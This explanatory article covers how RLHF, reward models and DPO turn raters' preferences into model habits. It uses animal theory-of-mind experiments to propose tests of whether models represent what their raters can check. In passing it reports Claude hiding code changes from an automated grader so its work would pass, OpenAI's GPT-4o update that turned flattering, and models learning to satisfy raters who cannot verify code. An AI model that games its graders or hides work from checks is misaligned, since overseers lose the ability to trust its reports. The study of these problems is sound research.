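# What Training on Human Feedback Teaches a Model About Its Raters

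## How ratings and corrections train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to improve text summaries. OpenAI then applied it to a wide range of instructions, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, InstructGPT. A rater is a person who scores, compares or corrects a model's outputs. A grader is the person, program or model that assigns the training score.

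A chatbot may start to answer in bulleted lists because its raters liked them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 conversations in which members of the public compared two chatbots, and found that people tended to prefer answers with lists and bold text. The team also trained a reward model, a network that predicts raters' preferences, on data without any lists. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, it favoured the list 51% of the time, about chance. When the team added list-favouring examples amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

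A chatbot that picks up such a habit may have learned only that lists score well. Or it may have learned something about the raters, for instance that they skim, and that a list looks thorough to a person who is skimming. Both would lead to the same bulleted answer on an ordinary prompt, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the chatbot learned. The training procedure is a sensible place to start, because it determines what information about raters can reach the model.

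### From raw text to a tuned policy

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a network's parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but has no particular tendency to be helpful. It can follow a question with another question instead of an answer, because that may well be what comes next on a web page.

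In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains to predict those responses just as it predicted web text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts in this stage.

The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each of a new set of prompts, and raters say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. They used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and fitted a reward model to the pairs.

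In the last stage, the model being trained writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model at this stage is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The raters' choices therefore affected the policy only through the scores of a reward model fitted to those choices.

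The method worked well enough to set a pattern for the field. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the newest policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them.

### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The raters supplied choices, however, and no numbers. To get from one to the other, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

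P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The model treats a rater's occasional choice of the lower-scored response as chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

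The reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, follows from the formula. For one comparison it is

L(φ) = −log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that the rater chose (w for winner), y_l the one the rater turned down, and r_φ the reward model's score, with φ standing for its parameters. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the rater really made. If the reward model puts the winner two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the loser two points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

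The function r_φ takes a prompt and a response as inputs but not the rater's identity, so all the contractors' judgements go into one common scale. That scale carries over to other people. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unfamiliar raters' choices, against 72.4% for raters whose data they had trained on. So the scores reflect something the raters had in common, but the result doesn't show whether that was a sense of quality or, for example, a liking for lists.

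### The penalty for drift

The reward model is reliable only for responses resembling those it was fitted to. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason for holding the policy near its starting point. Another is variety, since a policy that pursues the score alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

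maximise E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes. π_θ is the policy, with parameters θ, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The number β sets how much drift costs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt,

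KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with each y drawn from π_θ

The policy writes many responses. For each one, we calculate how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model and take the logarithm, then average the results. The average is zero when the two models agree completely, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write.

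If the policy has made a certain bulleted answer ten times as probable as it was, the penalty with β at 0.1 is about 0.23 reward points, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The policy can still learn a habit if raters like it enough for the added reward to outweigh the penalty. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, discussed why preference training makes models chattier despite the penalty in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*. He argued that a model has enough parameters to change a great deal and still satisfy the constraint on the data where developers measure it.

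### Training without a reward model, and without a rater

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues began with a formula for the best possible policy under the penalised objective and rearranged it, so that the policy's own probabilities supply the score. The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

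L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, with a larger change when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The formula still includes the reference model, so *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the drift penalty as implicit in DPO. DPO can train a policy directly on raters' choices, but in practice another network often makes the choices. Zhang and colleagues had the policy write five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The trained policy used more lists and bold text than before, even when they had removed both from the reward model's training data.

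Reinforcement learning from automatic checks, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, removes the rater from the scoring. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs a test suite on some code, and the result is the reward. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses this as a short last stage of about 10,000 prompts, after roughly a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs. DeepSeek used it much more for R1, training on reasoning problems at large scale and then finishing with a mixture of checks and preference reward models. Automatic graders also have exploitable regularities, so the question of what a model learns about its raters applies to programs too. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system grading its work, so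 that the work would pass.

### Kinds of feedback

Comparisons dominate the technical literature, but they are one of several things that a rater can give.

| Feedback | What the rater supplies | How it can enter training |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on one response | As a reward signal, or through a loss designed for unpaired verdicts |
| Comparison | A choice between responses, sometimes with its strength | Through a reward model or DPO |
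| Score against a rubric | Marks for named qualities, such as truthfulness | As a reward, or as pairs of higher- and lower-scored responses |
| Edit | A corrected version of the response | As a demonstration, or as the winner in a pair with the original |
| Written critique | Reasons, in prose | Through a revised response that takes the critique into account |

Corrective feedback, such as an edit or critique, shows or states what the output should have been, whereas a thumbs-down leaves the model to learn that by trial. Training can also discard part of a rater's feedback. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale on which raters marked how strongly they preferred one response over another. Before fitting the reward model, the developers reduced each mark to which response the rater preferred.

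How raters are asked to judge responses may also matter. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset, GPT-4 scores each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the highest average wins. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences there than in datasets that asked for an overall verdict, and suggested that the separate scores were the reason. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

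Laboratories say in general terms which of these they use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before giving this explanation, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

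Anthropic reports using comparisons to train Claude Opus 5. The model's July 2026 system card lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers, and the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for the model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic says the training mix for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

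Training can also use critiques that the model writes of its own responses. In the method Anthropic described in 2023, the model criticised and revised its responses using a list of principles, then trained by reinforcement learning on comparisons that an AI had made using the same principles. Fortune (2026) reported that self-critique and revision remain part of Claude's training. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its approach had changed significantly since 2023, and that Claude also uses its constitution, the document setting out its intended values, to create synthetic training data. Lambert notes that it is not public how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

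### What the data record

Rafailov and colleagues write a row in a preference dataset as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues converted all four of the datasets they studied to this form. Data collectors may keep more information, such as an identifier for each rater, but the reward model's loss doesn't include it. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, also asked for an overall mark from 1 to 7 and for yes-or-no answers on faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and they could tell their raters apart well enough to divide them into groups.

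A row of preference data usually doesn't record why the rater chose a response. A pharmacist who checked every item and someone who skimmed the list and liked the layout might both prefer the same bulleted answer about drug interactions. Their rows would be identical, and at the same point in training they would move the reward model's parameters by the same amount. The row also omits how much of the work the rater could see. Lambert points out that every response on offer may be wrong, in which case the rater has marked the least bad one as "chosen".

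Raters may also misunderstand what the person asking wanted. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the InstructGPT prompts, and the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these inferences might be wrong. The dataset recorded each contractor's choice but not the assumption behind it.

A model might still learn something about its raters from such data. Pretraining text contains many examples of people who check things and people who bluff, and thousands of choices together can show a pattern that no single row does. If raters regularly preferred confident falsehoods in medicine but rejected them in cooking, that would be a clue to what they knew. The model would have to infer this, though, because the data doesn't record what raters knew.

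## What would count as modelling the rater

Suppose a model in training has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The rater reads the answers but can't run code. One answer has a tidy comment above each step but fails on lists of even length, where it returns one of the two middle numbers instead of their average. Another answer is correct but has no comments. The rater misses the bug and prefers the commented answer. After many ratings like this, the model writes commented programs, and at least four things inside it could be responsible.

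The simplest thing a model can learn from raters' feedback is a fixed convention, which is a pattern in what raters reward, such as length, format or tone, that the model can follow without knowing why they reward it. For example, a model that has learned the convention "add comments" applies it to every program.

A convention can also depend on cues. The model might add code comments only when the user sounds like a beginner, for example when the prompt contains "I'm new to Python". This requires only a link between certain wording and a style, though it may look like consideration for the reader.

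In verdict prediction, the model represents what a rater or grader will approve, but not what the rater knows or believes. For example, it internally estimates that a commented program will score high, and that estimate affects what it writes. The estimate can be accurate without including any information about why the rater scores as they do.

In perspective modelling, the model also represents what the rater sees, believes or wants, and uses that to predict the verdict. In this case, it represents that the rater can't run the code and so will judge by appearance.

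If every training prompt came from someone who sounded like a beginner, and no rater could run code, all four would produce the same commented programs and get the same scores. The training objective depends only on each response's reward and its probability under the policy and the reference model. Two policies that give every response the same probability on every training prompt therefore have the same objective value, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

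Differences can appear once the situation changes. The table assumes that the model has to choose between the commented program and the correct one.

| What the model has | Beginner asks, rater can't run code (as in training) | Expert asks, rater can't run code | Beginner asks, rater runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed convention | Commented | Commented | Commented |
| Convention with a cue | Commented | No reason to add comments | Commented |
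| Verdict prediction | Commented | Commented, if past verdicts are the only guide | Commented, if past verdicts are the only guide |
| Perspective modelling | Commented | Commented | Correct |

A verdict predictor could also choose the correct program in the last column if its training had included scores from raters who ran code. Perspective modelling can make the same choice without such scores, because it works from what the rater can check.

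### Behaviour rules and mindreading

Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades in studying whether apes and infants have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes the classic test for children, the Sally–Anne task. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will think the marble is. To answer "in the basket", the child apparently has to represent a belief that differs from their own.

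Infants and apes can't answer such questions, so experimenters often measure where they look. In one series of films, an actor watched someone hide an object and then left. The object disappeared while the actor was away. Great apes looked towards where the actor had last seen it, although they knew it was gone.

Perner and Ruffman (2005) had already proposed a simpler explanation for similar results with infants. People tend to search for things where they last saw them, and an infant who has learned this rule will look in the right place without understanding that the searcher has beliefs. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, likewise attributed infants' early sensitivity to false beliefs to unconscious knowledge of lawful regularities.

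Povinelli and Vonk (2003) had earlier made a more general argument of this kind in *Chimpanzee minds*. They discussed experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking animal went for the food more often when the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it. One explanation is that it reasoned, "He saw the food, so he knows where it is." But to reason that way it must first have noticed that the dominant was present and facing the food, and that alone is enough to predict that the dominant will go after it, without any reasoning about what he saw or knows. Povinelli and Vonk argued that better controls of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would introduce another visible behaviour the animal could rely on.

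An experiment in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* illustrates the difficulty. A person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzee usually rushed to that bucket, but stayed put longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction. The review interprets this as evidence that chimpanzees understood the person's goal. But because the sound came in only one of the two cases, a rule such as "people walk towards noises" could produce the same result.

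The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raised a different doubt, that general processes such as attention and memory can produce behaviour that looks like mindreading, which she calls submentalising. An ape might look at a box because something about the scene drew its eye there. Similarly, the word "interpreter" in a prompt may make a language model more likely to write carefully tested code, regardless of who has the interpreter.

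A model could infer from a cue such as "I'm reading this on my phone" that a rater can't run code, and adjust its style accordingly. But training could also have attached that style directly to the cue, without the model inferring anything about the rater. This is true of any such cue, so changing the cue and seeing the style change doesn't show which has happened.

### Barriers and blindfolds

Heyes also proposed a way to decide between the two explanations, often called the goggles test. The subject learns something about seeing from its own experience, and the experimenter checks whether it applies this to someone else. Povinelli and Vonk described a version with two buckets. A chimpanzee learns that she can see with the blue bucket over her head but not with the red one. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't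 be relying on a rule about how people in blue buckets behave, because she has never seen any before. The test requires an arbitrary cue, and the subject must never have seen how others behave when it is present.

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others’ visual access*, describe an experiment in which Meltzoff and Brooks had 18-month-olds wear either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one that looked opaque but was see-through. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze to a toy.

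A later infant experiment added a false belief. All the infants watched the same film. An actor saw a toy go into a box, she put on a blindfold, and a puppet took the toy away. When the actor was about to search, 14 of the 18 infants who had worn an opaque blindfold looked first to the side where she had last seen the toy, compared with 6 of the 18 who had worn the trick blindfold.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues adapted this for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action in a false-belief test* (2019). Each ape first saw an experimenter move food and other objects behind a fabric barrier. The fabric was see-through up close for some apes and opaque for others, but both kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which an actor saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes. After the actor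 went behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor then came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds.

Thirty of the apes looked at either box during the reach. Those who knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, while those who knew it as see-through had no clear preference. If the barrier made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The groups' first looks didn't differ. Kano and colleagues also reported that other teams had struggled to replicate this version of the film test in humans. The looking-time result favours the mindreading account, but the evidence is modest because only one of two measures showed a difference, in 30 animals.

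Lonardo and colleagues found that pet dogs used what they had learned about screens to get a view for themselves, but gave no sign of applying it to what a person could see. The researchers put a transparent screen in one coloured tunnel and an opaque screen in another, and let the dogs learn which was which. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went straight to the transparent tunnel when they wanted to watch the experimenter, so most had learned the difference. Yet they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In a second task, the dogs didn't prefer to steal a treat from the place she couldn't see.

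A more abstract rule could explain even a positive result. Kano and colleagues acknowledged that the apes might have learned only that the barrier blocked a line of sight, and combined this with a rule they already had about how people behave when something is in the way. Povinelli later wrote that his earlier optimism about such experiments "requires considerable dampening".

### A test for trained models

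The same design could be used to test language models. An experimenter would change what the model believes about the rater, keep the surface cues fixed, and check whether the output changes in the direction the belief implies. This is difficult because language models usually acquire beliefs from text, so adding "this rater can run code" to the prompt changes both the belief and the cues.

One solution is to further train two copies of a model on documents about two panels of reviewers, K and M. The first copy's documents say that panel K has an interpreter and panel M sees only the text of the program. The second copy's documents reverse the two. Both copies receive the same prompt, which asks for a median function, says that panel K will review it, and sets a length limit that leaves room for either the comments or the even-length case, but not both. The letter K has the role of the fabric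 barrier. It means nothing by itself, and neither copy has seen a score from panel K. Contrastive belief experiments, which give a model opposite beliefs about its grader, follow the same logic.

The quantity of interest is

Δ = P(correct program | x, K can run code) − P(correct program | x, K can't run code)

where x is the shared prompt and each probability comes from the copy with that belief. A fixed convention predicts a Δ of zero. So does a convention with cues, because the prompt contains the same cues for both copies. Perspective modelling predicts a positive Δ. A clearly negative one would mean that the documents had affected the model, but not in the way that the belief implies.

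The documents should describe only what the reviewers can see and do, so that the model has to infer the verdict. They must not state what either panel likes, because a model told that panel K rewards comments could add them through verdict prediction alone.

A positive result would be evidence that the model represents the reviewers' access to the program and that this representation affects what it writes. The line-of-sight objection would still apply, since the model may have learned from web text that people with interpreters catch bugs. An experimenter could test whether the model represents beliefs with a case closer to Sally's. A reviewer with an interpreter watches the tests pass and leaves, then an edit breaks the program before the reviewer gives a verdict from memory. A model that tracks the reviewer's belief should predict approval, while one that tracks only the reviewer's equipment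 should predict that the reviewer will find the fault.

A positive result would not establish that feedback training produced the ability, because pretraining might have supplied it. The experimenter should therefore also test a copy of the model from before it received any feedback. Even if a model uses a fact about its reviewers when a prompt names the panel, it may not consider them at all on ordinary prompts.

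A negative result needs a check like the one Lonardo and colleagues ran on their dogs. If neither copy can identify which panel has an interpreter, the extra training has failed and the test reveals little. If both can but they write the same program, they have learned this but don't use it in this task, though they might in another. Chimpanzees failed goggles tests that involved begging or following a person's gaze, but passed one in which they could steal food.

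Ordinary theory-of-mind tests can't replace this experiment, because a model could pass them all and still write programs for its raters by habit. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews many such tests of language models and reports that most researchers reached sceptical conclusions. In one study, trivial alterations to familiar tasks made models fail, which suggests that they had relied on surface cues. Some of the models named in the review, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA2, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

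### Rater models in the algorithm and in the network

"Rater model" can mean either an assumption about raters that designers build into the learning algorithm or a representation of raters inside the trained network. Evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about the other.

The Bradley–Terry model is part of the training algorithm and includes nothing about what raters could see, but this doesn't limit what the policy's network can represent. The network may have learned a good deal from pretraining about people who can't run code, and it may use that knowledge to get higher scores.

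It is also possible for the training algorithm to contain a detailed model of the rater while the network contains none. Designers could write an algorithm that estimates how likely each rater is to notice a fault, and gives less weight to praise for programs that the rater couldn't check. The network might then learn simply to write correct programs.

Reward models complicate the distinction because they are themselves trained networks that predict verdicts. But the policy is a separate network and needn't contain a copy of the reward model. DPO trains a single network. Researchers can calculate its implicit reward by comparing the network's probabilities with those of the fixed reference model, but the trained network doesn't necessarily represent this number or use it when choosing what to write.

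*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) contrasts hand-written models of other agents with models that a network learns. Its network, ToMnet, observed simulated agents moving around a grid. One part summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarised its behaviour in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next move. When the agents could see only part of the grid, ToMnet learned to predict actions that resulted from false beliefs. So a network can acquire something like perspective modelling without its designers specifying how beliefs work. However, ToMnet's training directly rewarded accurate predictions of other agents, whereas RLHF rewards responses that score well.

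Designers can also train a network to represent beliefs. In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) trained a network that learned about beliefs by observing its own decisions, much as the infants learned about blindfolds by wearing them. The network learned to predict others' intentions accurately earlier in training when it was also learning to attribute beliefs.

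### When a set of rules becomes a model

A sceptic might say that there is no real difference between following cue rules and modelling a rater's perspective. With enough rules (comments for beginners, correct edge cases for reviewers with an interpreter, short lines for people on phones), a model would treat every rater appropriately. On this deflationary view, having such a set of rules is all there is to modelling the rater. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses a related position about apes, called "smart behaviour reading".

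The usual reply is that perspective modelling and a list of rules generalise differently. If a new rater sees only what a program prints and never the code, comments are useless and clear output matters more. Perspective modelling can lead to this conclusion the first time such a rater appears, whereas a list of rules needs an entry for the case. Cuzzolin likewise gives rare situations as one reason to want a machine theory of mind, but adds that it is an open question how a theory learned from observation could make up for missing observations.

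Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tested this kind of generalisation in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*. Nine ravens learned to look through a peephole into the next room to see where a person was hiding food. Later they hid food of their own while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of another raven. When the peephole was open, they finished hiding the food sooner and returned less often to improve the hiding place than when there was no view between the rooms. Ravens also behave this way when a competitor is visibly watching. None of these birds had seen another raven use the peephole, so they could not have learned a rule from watching others do it.

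Bugnyar and colleagues interpreted the result using a criterion from Andrew Whiten. By this criterion, an animal represents a mental state when it groups many causes and effects under one internal code, which Whiten called an intervening variable. In the programming example, suppose five cues indicate that a rater can't run code, and this should affect four features of the answer. Separate rules would need 20 links, one for each pair of cue and feature. A model with a single variable for "can't run it" needs only nine, five into the variable and four out of it. If it then learns a sixth cue, one new link lets that cue affect all four features, while a model with separate rules has to learn four more links.

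The sceptic can make the rules more abstract, until one of them is "raters judge by what they can check". But to apply this rule correctly to unfamiliar raters, a model would have to represent what each of them could check, which is already perspective modelling in the sense used here. The disagreement is then mostly about words, and it is more useful to ask how far the ability extends.

A model's understanding of its rater may be limited. Apperly and Butterfill describe a minimal theory of mind that tracks what others have encountered and where, without representing beliefs as such. It is enough for many false-belief tests about an object's location, but not for false beliefs about an object's identity. The ravens also had a limit, since as a group they showed no clear preference for hiding food in the parts of the room that an observer at the open peephole couldn't see. A language model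 might similarly adjust to a rater who can't run code, but fail to anticipate the verdict of one who tested the program before the last edit.

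## How a rater's habit becomes the model's habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one with a bulleted list and one without, and choose the list 65% of the time. The model that wrote the answers uses a list half the time. RLHF can turn the raters' mild preference into a model that uses lists almost every time, and the formulas for the reward model and the drift penalty are enough to work out how.

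### From choices to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that best fits these choices is the logarithm of the odds:

r_list − r_plain = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

This gap can come only from pairs in which one answer has a list and the other doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call these mixed pairs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying models that agree with a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks.

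When mixed pairs differ in other ways too, the average gap depends on the average log-odds, which can be negative even for a format that wins most comparisons. Suppose lists win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the list leaves out an important warning and wins only 1% of the time. Lists then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model gives lists a slightly lower average score.

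This calculation doesn't include the raters' reasons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds the rater's state, writing the score as r(x, y | s), where s stands for things like the rater's mood and attention. Developers fit a single r(x, y) to ratings made in many states. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the ratings come from conditions that make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. If raters would otherwise choose it half the time, the overall rate rises to 53% and the score gap to 0.12. Collecting more ratings under the same mix of conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but wouldn't bring it back to 50%.

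Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis concerns raters under psychological strain, and they have no direct evidence that such a shift has occurred in preference data. But the same algebra would apply if s were a belief. If a fifth of the raters wrongly thought that someone had fact-checked the answers that contained lists, the reward model would learn the same gap of 0.12.

Shapira and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity. A rater might choose an answer that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, or because the rater has the same misconception. If both reasons lead to the same choices, the scores will be identical. The researchers conjecture that shared misconceptions matter more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they didn't test this.

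### Which features get the credit

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and training has to divide the credit between them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the researchers worked out how a single comparison changes a reward model's scores. An ordinary, or explicit, reward model turns a prompt and response into a hidden representation h, which is a long list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = u · h, where u is the list of weights. If training adjusts only these weights, one comparison changes them by

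Δu = η · g · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and g is the probability the reward model currently gives to the choice the rater didn't make. Anything the two responses have in common cancels in the subtraction, so only their differences get credit or blame, including differences the rater never noticed.

Suppose h contains two numbers, one for correctness and one for lists, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. A rater who checks facts and ignores layout chooses a correct list over an incorrect paragraph. The difference in h between the two responses is (1, 1), so both features get the same credit even though the layout had no effect on the choice.

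Other pairs can correct this. Imagine 100 comparisons in which the rater always picks the correct answer. The correct answer has the list in 80 of them, and the incorrect answer has it in the other 20. At the start of training, correctness gets 100 units of credit and lists get 80 − 20 = 60. With much longer training, the weight on lists becomes negligible compared with the weight on correctness, because correctness alone predicts every choice. If training stops early, lists keep some of their credit. If the correct answer has the list in all 100 comparisons, the two features can't be separated and keep sharing the credit equally.

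How common a feature is also matters. If a model uses lists with probability p and writes its responses independently, the chance that only one response in a pair uses a list is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 50%, but less than 10% when p is 5%. Training can still give a lot of weight to a feature found in few pairs if it reliably distinguishes the preferred response from the other, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a small batch of list-favouring examples.

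A third influence is how strongly the network represents the feature. If a list adds 2 to its number in h while correctness adds 1, the same update gives the list twice as much weight. The score multiplies each weight by the matching number, so the list contributes four times as much as correctness, or four-fifths of the new gap. In the median-function example, the network may well represent comments more strongly than correctness, since comments are visible on the page while finding the bug requires working through the code.

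In the extreme case, the network doesn't represent correctness, so lists are the best available predictor in the 100 comparisons. The best-fitting score gap is then ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39. Although nobody here cared about lists, this is more than double the gap for raters who choose lists 65% of the time because they like them.

These calculations hold the hidden representations fixed. Razin and colleagues made the same assumption in their theory, but when they trained the whole network in experiments, the results still matched the main predictions.

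### When the policy is its own reward model

DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities that the policy gives to particular tokens, with no separate set of weights for scoring. Razin and colleagues compared this implicit reward with explicit reward models, using the same starting models, data and loss for both.

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models weren't just failing to tell the reworded responses apart. They almost always ranked disagreement above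 agreement.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so if training makes "yes" more likely at some point in a response, alternatives such as "certainly" can become less likely. When an answer's score is based on these probabilities, training that raises the score can therefore lower the score of a reworded version. An explicit reward model tends to raise both scores because its hidden representations of the two answers are similar.

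Some researchers had suggested a different explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, even though the same language model never produced a valid route.

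The difference was smaller on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward models generally did worse than the explicit ones on reworded and translated responses, and about as well or better on mathematics and code. The explicit models also lost some accuracy when the wording changed.

A habit learned through DPO may be tied more closely to particular words, while one learned through an explicit reward model is more likely to follow the meaning behind them. But agreeing is still only a convention, whatever words the model uses.

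### From scores to a habit

After the reward model scores a response, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. In its simplest form, the update is

Δθ ∝ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Here b is a baseline, such as the average score, and ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more probable. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. PPO also limits the size of each step. The score affects how far the parameters move, but the policy doesn't receive it as an input, and the formula has no term for the rater's beliefs.

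If training continues until the penalised objective is as large as possible, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a total Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. A smaller β makes this factor more extreme. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after the multiplication, whatever its score.

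To see why this policy is the best one, call it π* and use its formula to replace r in the objective. For a given prompt, the objective for any policy π becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. DPO starts from this same formula.

For two kinds of answer, training multiplies the starting odds by exp(score gap / β). The starting model writes lists half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. With β at 1, the odds become exp(0.62), or about 1.86 to 1, and the model writes lists 65% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds become exp(6.2), or about 490 to 1, and it writes lists 99.8% of the time.

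| How often raters choose lists | Score gap | Lists after training, β = 1 | Lists after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the two-answer version of this result and gives the 80% example. It reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the right-hand column is the more realistic one. At a β of 0.1, even the 3-point shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example becomes a majority of more than three to one. Starting with few lists offers limited protection, since a 65% preference for lists would raise their use from 5% to 96% at the same β.

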